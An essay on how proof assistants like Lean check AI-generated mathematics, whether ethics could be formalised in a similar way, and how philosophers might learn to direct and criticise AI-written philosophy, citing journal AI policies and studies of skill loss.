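Mathematicians had collected precise problems long before AI could solve them. Paul Erdős alone posed more than a thousand, and a public website now lists them with their current status. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form three such pairs, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four points can form five. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a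 language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. Erdős's question was precise enough that nobody had to debate whether the model had answered it, which is true of few questions on philosophers' lists.

Mathematicians had also built Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems written in Lean and checked by human experts. It already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so everyone knew what Alpöge's code had to prove. Where Mathlib has gaps, even stating a problem in Lean can take a lot of work. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project collects Lean statements of open problems. One proposed entry, for the Hodge conjecture in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

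Moral philosophy has nothing like Mathlib. The word "harm" may have different meanings in two papers, and choosing one meaning for a library might amount to taking sides in the dispute.

Mathematicians began this work for their own use and still find it useful. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) describes using Lean and AI to improve ordinary research papers and gives instructions for colleagues who want to verify theirs. This is encouraging for groundwork in philosophy, because precise questions and definitions would be worth having even if AI progress stalled.

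### How Lean checks a proof

The Lean website includes a short proof that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. The code first defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that can't be divided by any number between 1 and itself. It then takes any number *n* greater than 1 and considers two cases:

1. If *n* is prime, it is its own prime factor, because every number divides itself.
2. If *n* is not prime, some number *k* between 1 and *n* divides it. By the same theorem, *k* has a prime factor *p*. Since *p* divides *k* and *k* divides *n*, *p* divides *n*.

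If *n* is 84, *k* might be 12. That isn't prime either, so the proof moves to a divisor of 12, such as 4, and then to 2, which is prime.

The second case uses the theorem in its own proof, which looks circular. Lean allows this because *k* is smaller than *n*, so the process must end. If the author had forgotten to show that *k* is smaller, Lean would have rejected the proof.

The author also leaves some small steps for Lean to fill in automatically. This doesn't weaken the check, because Lean turns the finished proof into a long expression built only from definitions, axioms and rules of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks all of it. The kernel could have bugs, so Breitner (2026) recommends in *Riemann con leche* that proofs also be run through several independent checkers. In 2026, AI was very good at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers responded by adding new checkers,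 as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The code uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", and in Lean the natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it accepts the statement as well-formed. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because someone can prove it and mistakenly announce a breakthrough.

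People usually catch such slips by reading the statement, but that can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports that nobody had yet claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

### Solving, checking and understanding

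On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on open problems. Weinberg counted 337 results in them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. It reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

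By October 10, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, three proofs had been withdrawn, and 14 others had needed repairs. The Lean code that comes with a paper may not check its main result. Of 290 theorems with such code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

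The loudest complaints were about readability. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In texts included in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says she found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, she says, and its key claims were scattered throughout the paper. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls most of the write-ups impenetrable and adds that many of the formal versions differ from the informal ones in subtle or significant ways. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding AI's results. Weinberg reports that AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies,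 called the release the beginning of human understanding, not its completion.

The case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture went better. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random data with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an unreleased Claude model. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, hadn't yet understood the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing it anyway: it has a Lean certificate, and other experts had already gone through and understood it. Four of those experts had written an exposition for everyone else.

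Even so, a computer scientist with 137,000 followers announced that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. But the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had never expected to exist. So people can misapply a theorem that experts have checked and understood. An ethical theorem would be at least as easy to misuse, because someone who dislikes a policy could cite it without mentioning its assumptions.

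Nobody has yet explained the Riemann proof in this way. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Williams reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Computers can check 17 million lines of Lean faster than people can check 900 pages of ordinary mathematics.

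| Result | Who solved it | Formal check | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October release | An OpenAI model | Complete for 42% of the results by October 10 | Almost none at first |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, with a Claude model | Complete | Several experts, with a written exposition |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Complete, by several independent checkers | Still to come |

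Mathematicians can wait for an explanation of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They already expect the hypothesis to be true, so they mainly hope that a proof will bring new ideas. Avigad and colleagues make a similar point about formal proofs of theorems that nobody doubted. After an AI company formalised a sphere-packing result, the researchers already working on it found it easier to throw the company's code away than to clean it up. A hospital deciding whom to treat can't wait ten years for someone to explain an AI's moral theory, so in practical ethics the explanation has to come with the result.

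### From three axioms to disputed ones

Lean can list the axioms on which a theorem depends. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, including a version of the axiom of choice. Nearly all mathematicians are happy to rely on these.

A formal argument in ethics could come with a similar list, which would be very useful. Readers could see at once which assumptions they needed to accept. But the list would contain exactly the claims that people argue about, and population ethics has good examples. Consider three populations, with well-being measured on a scale where lives above 0 are worth living:

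| Population | Who is in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 90 | 9,000 | 90 |
| B | The same 100 people at 91, and 9,900 others at 1 | 19,000 | 1.9 |
| C | The same 10,000 people as in B, all at 2 | 20,000 | 2 |

Now consider four axioms:

- **Addition:** If a change makes everyone better off and adds only people whose lives are worth living, the result is better.
- **Equality:** Of two populations of the same size, one with a higher total and perfect equality is better than one with a lower total and inequality.
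- **Transitivity:** If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
- **Quality:** A large population with lives barely worth living is never better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

The addition axiom implies that B is better than A, and the equality axiom implies that C is better than B. Transitivity then implies that C is better than A. But people at 90 have excellent lives and people at 2 have lives barely worth living, so the quality axiom implies that C is not better than A. The four axioms therefore can't all be true.

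The economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a proof along these lines in 1989, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved similar results from weaker axioms. To check this one in Lean, you would define "better than" as a relation between populations, enter the four axioms as assumptions and derive a contradiction. If the kernel accepts the proof, no ranking of populations satisfies all four axioms, not even one that nobody has thought of yet.

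Lean can also confirm that giving up one axiom is enough to make the rest consistent. Ranking populations by total well-being violates only quality, ranking them by average well-being violates only addition, and ranking them by their happiest member's well-being violates only equality. But consistency is a low standard for a moral theory. Lean would accept the last ranking, even though it places a world with one ecstatic person and a billion in agony above one where everyone is almost as happy as that person.

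The checker leaves open which axiom to reject:

| Axiom rejected | What you must then accept | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Making 100 people happier and adding 9,900 lives worth living may be no improvement | People who rank populations by their average |
| Equality | C may be no better than B, despite its higher total and perfect equality | Some who give special weight to the best lives |
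| Transitivity | C can be better than B, and B better than A, without C being better than A | Stuart Rachels, among others |
| Quality | 10,000 lives barely worth living can be better than 100 excellent ones | People who rank populations by their total |

To choose, people still have to decide which of these judgments they are least sure of. The theorem won't settle that, even with more computing, but AI could help by working out what else each choice implies.

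The translation into Lean can also go wrong, as it did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone typing the addition axiom leaves out the condition that the added people have lives worth living. The axiom then implies that making 100 people slightly happier is an improvement even if it means creating 9,900 people in agony. Lean still accepts the proof, because the new axiom is stronger than the old one, though the theorem is nearly worthless, since everyone should reject the new axiom. Mathlib's shared definitions prevent many such mistakes in mathematics, but in moral arguments someone has to read every axiom.

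### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth hoped to derive a moral principle that everyone who acts at all must accept, which would be much more useful than proving that attractive principles conflict. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whenever I act, I have a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
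3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
4. My reason for claiming this right is that I act for purposes, so I must grant the same right to everyone else who does.

In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published a formal version of Gewirth's argument that they had checked with Isabelle, another proof assistant. Standard logic has no way to express "ought" or the first-person viewpoint, so they had to encode a logic that does. The check shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the premises and definitions in their version.

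Many critics reject the third step. I can need my freedom, and want you not to interfere with it, without believing that you owe me anything. A formal version can't avoid this problem, because something in its premises, definitions or logic has to connect what I need with what you ought to do. But formalising the argument makes that connection easier to find. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must then reject some part of the formal version, and can be asked which part.

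Arguments like Gewirth's, unlike the population theorem, also need a check that their premises are consistent. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so a formally valid proof from such premises doesn't support its conclusion. Software can often show that premises are consistent by finding an example in which they all hold.

### Asking AI for new theorems in ethics

One writer who expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at most other things makes an exception for proofs. Nobody knows how to train AI to be good at philosophy in general or how to tell whether the training worked, but people can check a proof. AI can also try combinations of axioms much faster than a philosopher.

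As a quick test, the writer asked Claude in three separate sessions to find a new impossibility theorem. The first result, which the writer thought was already fairly obvious, was that being uncertain between moral theories doesn't help anyone escape Arrhenius's theorem. The second result followed from a definition alone. The third was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970.

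A philosopher who replied was even less impressed. The first proof introduced an axiom it never used, and a supposedly formal axiom in the second contained "e.g." The philosopher had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy generally, and suggested this might be because their training data contains an enormous amount of bad philosophical reasoning but little bad mathematical reasoning.

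Lean would have helped with some of this. It can't process an axiom with a vague "e.g." in it, and it can flag assumptions that a proof doesn't use. The proposal also cites John Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a form of utilitarianism from conditions on rational choice. The philosopher pointed out that the proposal had left out the condition that society's preferences must be rational in the same sense as each individual's. Lean would have caught this omission, because it would not accept a proof without that condition.

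But the main problem with Claude's theorems was that they were uninteresting, and Lean can't detect that. Models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis should have little trouble with proofs in ethics, since the ones that matter are usually short. The hard part is finding axioms that people care about and didn't already know to be in conflict. Mathematicians had partly solved this problem by listing what they wanted to know, and philosophers could do the same with sets of attractive axioms that nobody has yet proved consistent or inconsistent. Such a list would save people from searching through many correct but trivial theorems, and with it the proposal looks like one of the best early uses of AI in moral philosophy.

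The writer also worries that training AI specifically to do philosophy would make it better at persuading people of false views. Starting with proofs is safer, because a reader who dislikes a proof's conclusion can look for an axiom to reject.

### Strohmaier's case for scale

Strohmaier expects AI to do far more than prove theorems. He argues that philosophy will become capital-intensive, meaning that results will depend heavily on how much computing people can pay for. His main reason is that philosophical questions depend on one another across fields. For instance, whether a promise made to a man before he developed advanced dementia must still be kept may depend on whether he is still the same person, which is a question in metaphysics. AI systems could collect relevant claims from many debates, formalise published theories and search for counterexamples. Strohmaier thinks they are already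 original enough for this, and that their bad prose wouldn't matter.

The October results support the point about connections. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. A system trained on all of philosophy might likewise find that an argument about personal identity solves a problem about promises.

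Strohmaier's claim that more computing brings better results is harder to accept for most of ethics. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 answers to difficult moral questions, of which 10 are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. The judge will accept 9 good answers and about 50 bad ones. If the AI writes a million answers of the same quality, the judge will accept 9,000 good ones and about 50,000 bad ones, so an accepted answer will be no more likely to be good. A formal checker accepts almost no invalid proofs, which is why searching on a huge scale works so well in mathematics.

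Funding will probably achieve most where people can check the results, as in decision theory and parts of ethics. Weinberg points out that philosophers often ask whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment, whether an argument is valid, or what a belief implies. These questions have answers, and AI should be good at finding them.

Formalising published theories will also cause disputes. If an AI finds a counterexample to its own formal version of Kant's ethics, Kantians can reply that Kant never held that view. They will sometimes be right, and either way someone has to compare the formal version with what Kant wrote. Mathematicians face the same problem when comparing Lean code with a paper, but they can usually ask the paper's author what was meant and get a precise answer.

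### Could Pensatura become a library for philosophy?

Pensatura is the nearest thing philosophy has to Mathlib, though it is only a prototype. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) states the goal as "philosophy on demand", quick enough to inform important decisions and eventually covering policymaking and medicine as well as AI. The system stores arguments with their premises. When it interprets a text, it also keeps the source and any rival readings, and it separates its own improvements from what the author argued. This is a sensible response to the dispute about Kant, since critics can see which reading the system used and propose another.

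Storing arguments this way also makes it easier to see which ones new evidence affects. If 400 arguments assume that fish feel pain and new research casts doubt on this, the system can find all 400. Mathematicians rarely need to do this, because a proved theorem stays proved. In philosophy it could save a great deal of work, but only if the links between arguments are correct. A bad definition shared by many arguments could undermine them all.

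Many good moral arguments make their conclusions more plausible without proving them, and Lean can't measure by how much. Pensatura therefore also includes what its developers call machinery for probabilistic assessment. This could stop people from reading too much into a valid argument. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 80% likely, there is only about a 33% chance that all five are true, even if Lean has checked every step. But someone still has to estimate those probabilities, and if the AI does it, the calculation will look more objective than it is.

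Weinberg, who introduced Clay's post, is ambivalent about the project, partly because it treats philosophy as a way of producing answers. A decision-maker may not object to that. Clay and Ontiveros should worry more about the warning from Avigad and colleagues that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. If Pensatura stores far more arguments than people consult, its library could end up like the sphere-packing code.

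They could begin by taking 50 arguments that Pensatura has formalised, showing only the formal versions to philosophers who know Lean, and asking them to translate each one into plain English. Other philosophers would then compare these translations with the original texts. If many of them don't match, Lean has been checking different arguments from the ones people wanted checked. The test would take a few weeks, and the hardest part might be finding enough philosophers who can read the code.

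## Training people to direct and criticise AI-written philosophy

Most AI-written philosophy is ordinary prose that no proof assistant can check, so a person has to choose what the system works on and find the faults in the result. Philosophers learned to do this with human work by writing papers, defending them in seminars and doing small research jobs for senior colleagues. AI can now do many of those jobs and write the papers.

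### An article written mostly by Claude

In July 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved each draft, while Claude did the rest. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to the way "a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student in some fields".

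Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, notes that the case is unusually well documented because the article includes a report on how Goldstein worked with Claude. Goldstein is the only listed author, and the acknowledgments mention Claude. Jason Brennan, the journal's editor in chief, explained that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems as authors.

Goldstein says his goal is to discover new, important truths and that using AI well produces more of them. He encouraged other philosophers to use it more and gave them eight tips. His post had drawn more than 340 comments by late September, some delighted and some furious. Many critics called the article wordy and clumsy. Svensson replies that such writing is hardly a new problem in philosophy.

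Brennan described the publication as an experiment. In remarks quoted in Linacre's *Philosophically speaking* (2026), he said it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure when AI does this much, and that the comments on Goldstein's post might inform the journal's policy. They apparently did, as the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content less than two weeks after the post appeared (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*).

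The editors justified the ban on the grounds that journals identify and credential talented researchers as well as spread new knowledge. There are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to credential people. This reason would hold even if AI-written papers were excellent, because a hiring committee that reads one learns little about whether the candidate can do philosophy. But directing AI is also becoming a research skill, and the ban prevents anyone from demonstrating it in the journal. A separate section for AI-written papers could solve this if each paper came with a full record of the work, though referees would then have to judge the record too.

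The case also tests a rule proposed by the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum and discussed in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026). The rule is that writers may ask an AI to do whatever they may ask a human to do, other things being equal. It permits asking for objections, cuts or a final fact-check, and forbids passing off an AI's article as your own. Goldstein hid nothing, but a person who had written most of an article would normally be its co-author, and Wiley's rules left no way to treat Claude as one.

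### The skills of a supervisor

The title of Weinberg (2026), *Simply a matter of not letting the student get away with anything*, describes graduate advising, and it also fits Goldstein's role. Supervising an AI is harder in some ways. A student often hesitates over a step they don't understand, and the adviser notices, but a language model's weak steps are usually as fluent as its strong ones. A student may also take a month to write a chapter, which gives the adviser time to think.

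The supervisor first has to choose a question, as Goldstein did by supplying the thesis. To do this well, the supervisor needs to know what would follow from each answer and whether the question rests on a confusion, because a model will often write a confident-sounding paper even when the question is badly framed.

The reader then has to find arguments that sound good but fail, and notice answers the draft leaves out. Noticing missing answers is harder because nothing in the text points to them. It depends on knowing the subject well, or at least on regularly asking what a sensible opponent would say.

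Resisting persuasion is a separate skill. In the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, most people didn't notice that the AI's advice had influenced them, so a supervisor who feels unmoved may still have been influenced. Writing down a verdict and a confidence level before reading the AI's argument helps, as does asking for an equally strong case for the opposite conclusion. The next day, the supervisor can try to restate the argument from memory. If they easily remember the conclusion but not the reasons, much of the argument's persuasive force probably came from its prose.

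Supervisors also need to know when to stop, because an AI can always produce another objection and another reply. One possible rule is to stop when ten objections in a row have changed neither a premise nor the conclusion. Ten is arbitrary, but any limit set in advance is better than stopping when the draft supports what the supervisor already believed. Sometimes the right decision is to drop the thesis, especially if every repair creates the need for another.

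### A promise that nobody remembers

Suppose an AI system gives this argument about Ruth, from the archive's example case, who promised never to put her father in a care home before he developed dementia:

1. A promise binds us only because breaking it would let down the person we made it to.
2. Ruth's father has forgotten the promise, so moving him wouldn't let him down.
3. So the promise no longer binds Ruth.

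Each line sounds reasonable, and many families would be relieved by the conclusion. But "let down" can mean either making someone feel disappointed or failing to do what you owe them. A critic can find the mistake by reading both premises with the first meaning, then both with the second.

Neither meaning of "let down" makes both premises plausible. If it means causing disappointment, the second premise is plausible but the first is not. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will look after her dog, then has it put down the day after her funeral. She can't be disappointed, but he still broke a promise that bound him. If "let down" means failing someone, the first premise is more plausible, but the second no longer follows from the father's forgetting, since the man failed his friend even though she will never know what happened to her dog.

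Lean wouldn't catch this if whoever formalised the argument used one symbol for both meanings. The argument would then be perfectly valid.

The critic hasn't shown that Ruth should keep her father at home, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The argument also assumes that the promise either requires Ruth to care for him at home or doesn't bind her at all. The bus driver in the archive example saw a third option, which was to honour what her father was really asking for, though not his exact words. A reader could check all three numbered lines without thinking of this option.

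### Does using AI weaken people's skills?

Some of the best evidence comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In four 90-minute sessions, students practised problems with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Then everyone took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and had no clear effect on exam scores. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less.

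Adults who learn on the job can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. The AI group was not clearly faster at the tasks, and it averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill tested that is closest to criticising an argument.

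How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Programmers who had it write the code did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions did much better. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who learned more may already have been more curious.

Evidence on writing is thinner. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This suggests that the ChatGPT users gave their essays little thought. But people can forget their exact sentences and still understand their argument, and 18 people is a small group.

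Those studies are about skills that people were still acquiring or using for a single task, but a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopies is about experienced doctors. After four clinics introduced AI that points out growths, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Still, the result is a warning for philosophers who assume that having a doctorate will protect their skills.

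AI can also teach well. In an experiment with 194 physics students at Harvard, also published in 2025, students using an AI tutor carefully designed by their instructors learned about twice as much as they did in an active-learning class. So it seems that AI use does not always weaken thinking, but people fail to learn a step when the AI does it for them.

### How far this applies to philosophy

None of these experiments tested whether people got worse at judging moral arguments. Most used tasks with right answers, and the longest lasted weeks or months, while philosophers train for years.

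It is also unclear whether to measure how well people work without AI. A philosopher who directs AI will nearly always have it available, so a poor score without it might not matter for drafting and searching, just as few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. Unaided skill matters much more for criticism, because a critic who needs a model to find the flaw in a model's argument isn't giving an independent check, particularly if both models make the same mistakes.

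Lost skills may also be harder to notice in philosophy. The Turkish students believed they had learned, but their exam results showed otherwise. Someone who can no longer tell a good objection from a bad one may keep publishing for years without any comparable check. But philosophers enjoy arguing, and many argue with chatbots, which is closer to asking for explanations than to handing over the work.

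A few philosophy departments could run the missing experiment together. They would randomly assign students to write six short criticisms of arguments either alone or with a chatbot, then test everyone without AI on new arguments with known flaws. With 64 students in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Students in a third group could write their own criticisms before consulting the chatbot, the policy many teachers would most like to know about.

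### Practice without AI

The philosophy department at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, has adopted the simplest policy, banning deliberate AI use in its courses "in any capacity and for any purpose" (Weinberg 2026, *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*). Students may not use AI to summarise readings, think of ideas, edit their prose or compile a bibliography. The faculty voted for the ban unanimously. One of them, Shane Ewegen, told the student newspaper that they wanted to avoid having six conflicting policies and had discussed the dangers AI poses to students' ability to think. For now the ban also applies to the department's teachers, none of whom want to use AI.

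The experiments give this policy some support, since people who practised without help did better when working alone. The policy also lets students work out a view before a fluent AI offers one, an experience that later courses can't easily restore.

But the policy bans more than the evidence supports. The department's stated reason is that AI undermines thinking, reading, writing, speaking, reasoning and living ethically. An AI tutor that only gives hints probably undermines none of these, and students learn little by formatting a bibliography. Students who never use AI in a philosophy course also get no practice there at finding faults in what it writes. A ban on AI editing may also disadvantage some students more than others. In the study of American science dissertations that Weinberg discusses, AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking backgrounds.

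A commenter on Trinity's ban objected that nobody could enforce it. Others replied that students still learn from it what the department expects, and may come to accept the norm. That may work in a small department whose teachers all follow the rule. Elsewhere, honest students could get lower marks than dishonest ones.

Teachers can avoid much of this by testing students in person. Joe Cruz, whose essay Weinberg links to, wants courses in which analysis takes the form of "a debate or an oral defense or a group discussion", with classes small enough for this to work. An oral exam makes students answer an objection they haven't seen, the same skill they will need with AI. But it takes far more teaching time. Examining 60 students for 20 minutes each takes 20 hours.

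Some arguments for a ban have nothing to do with learning, so experiments on learning can't settle them. The Edinburgh philosophy department's objections, listed in Daily Nous' *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?* (2026), include AI companies' use of texts without their authors' consent, the energy AI uses, and the profit motive behind AI.

In *Philosophie studieren mit KI* (Handling Ideas, 2026), Martin Lenz suggests a better way to decide what to forbid. He asks teachers to justify their rules by saying what a course is supposed to teach and whether a particular use of AI helps or hinders that. By this test, a first course on constructing arguments should probably forbid AI, but a later course on criticising AI-written arguments can't.

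### Supervised use with disclosure

The University of Pittsburgh's Department of History and Philosophy of Science has drafted a policy that allows graduate students some use of AI. The draft, reproduced in *Pitt HPS's AI Policy* (Weinberg 2026), covers research papers, the dissertation and its prospectus. Its four parts address responsibility, transparency, intelligibility and writing, and a student who breaches any of them violates academic integrity.

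Rules like these let experienced teachers supervise students as they learn a skill they will need. But a student can disclose every use of AI without learning anything. "Claude suggested the objection in section three" may be honest, but if the exercise was to find objections, the student didn't do it. A teacher could therefore ask for a short log of the student's own criticism, written before consulting the AI, followed by the AI's suggestions and the student's reasons for rejecting any of them. Because anyone can accept a good suggestion, the teacher would probably learn most from the rejections.

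Journals have been testing disclosure for longer, with mixed results. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) covers the rules of the journal *Ethics*, which bars AI authors and requires people to state which tools they used and how. One reader, Kenny Easwaran, at first took the policy to mean that pasting in any sentence from a language model was plagiarism. Clarifications in the comments persuaded him that it allowed an author to have AI cut a rough paragraph from twelve sentences to four. Even a professional philosopher can misread such a rule, so first-year students will need examples of what it allows.

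Journals' AI policies differ. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations, and the journal may publicly retract articles that break this rule. The American Journal of Political Science's *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026) prioritises transparency and accountability. Wiley publishes both this journal and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and the revised policy came out in the same month as the ban at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, so the difference between them doesn't come from the publisher.

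Journals require authors to disclose AI help, but authors who do so lose reputation, and those who relied on it most have the most to lose. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, identifies this as the main weakness of disclosure and proposes a separate kind of journal in which authors openly track the AI's assistance. This would remove the penalty inside that journal, but hiring committees might still count its papers for less. A reader quoted in Leiter Reports' *a public choice analysis of the new ai policy* (2026) doubts disclosure on the grounds that a stranger's pledge carries no weight.

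Both problems are smaller in teaching, which Loi deliberately leaves aside. A supervisor knows the student, can ask them to explain any step, and can reward a candid log with a better mark. It is also easier to be candid about a draft than about a publication that might decide a career.

In some fields, the stigma may be shifting from using AI to not using it. Skorburg (2026), in *Skill Issue*, cites the Yale statistician P. M. Aronow, who argues that a quantitative paper without an AI disclosure is suspect because its author either hid the use of AI or was careless not to check the work with it. The mathematician Daniel Litt ran 20 of his own published papers through an AI reviewing tool, and 272 of its 278 comments identified real issues. Skorburg asks whether philosophers should also have AI check their work.

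AI tools that list the problems in a paper can probably help find misquotations, invalid steps and terms that change meaning. But Litt could recognise a genuine issue because he is an expert on his own papers. A student who received 278 comments on a moral argument would have to decide which ones mattered, and accepting all of them could easily make the paper worse. Students should therefore learn to criticise arguments before they rely on such a tool, or at least write their own list of problems before they see the tool's.

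Svensson worries that philosophers who work with AI may be giving their best ideas to companies that hope to replace them. Disclosure rules don't remove this risk from supervised use, but departments can reduce it by using services that don't train on what users send.

### Exercises with planted errors

Gabriel Recchia proposed planting mistakes in sound arguments to test AI, but the same material could train people. Students would read an argument, decide whether it has a flaw and where, and immediately learn whether they were right. Beginners in philosophy rarely get feedback that quick or clear, and AI can write new exercises at very little cost.

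Practice at analysing arguments seems to improve reasoning. In a 2018 study, Cullen and colleagues compared students in a 12-week seminar with similar students who hadn't taken it. The seminar students diagrammed the arguments in contemporary philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. They improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than the other students on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. Students weren't assigned at random, and weekly feedback from a good teacher might have helped whatever the exercise was. But the improvement did carry over from philosophy papers to a different kind of test.

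Badly designed exercises would train people to see flaws in sound arguments. A student might read 20 flawed arguments and 20 sound ones, and report a flaw in 18 of the first group (90%) and 10 of the second (50%). At those rates, if the student then read 100 arguments of which only 10 were flawed, they would correctly reject 9 and wrongly reject 45, so five out of six rejections would be mistakes. Exercises should therefore include plenty of sound arguments, and teachers should penalise wrong accusations as severely as missed flaws.

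Planted errors are also tidier than natural ones. A model asked to insert a flaw will tend to choose a familiar kind, such as a missing premise or a word used in two senses, and students may learn to spot those few patterns instead of thinking about the subject. To teach students to notice a missing alternative, a teacher could take a published paper that weighs three answers, remove every trace of one, and ask what a fair author would have added. Some exercises should also use real AI output that experts have already marked, and should show students where the experts disagreed.

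### Jobs in companies and institutes

A 2026 news item in *Philosophy Now* (Issue 175) is headlined "Jobs bonanza as AI companies recruit philosophers". People in such jobs can see how a model behaves before its release, and their criticism can change it. They also learn which philosophical questions come up when engineers have to make a decision within days, which few seminars teach.

AI companies have drawbacks as places to train critics. A company can keep its philosophers' findings private, and employees may hesitate to criticise a product their salary depends on. Companies also have good reason to hire people who already reason well, so they take in trained critics faster than they train new ones. If the best young teachers leave universities for AI companies, fewer people will be left to train the next group.

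Institutes offer more independence. LSE's new group, funded by the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures, has four-year posts, which are long enough for someone to learn a field and publish criticism of it. But there are only two such posts so far, and outsiders can usually test only the models that companies have released. Short fellowships that place academic philosophers inside a company, with a written right to publish, would combine some advantages of both, if companies agreed to them.

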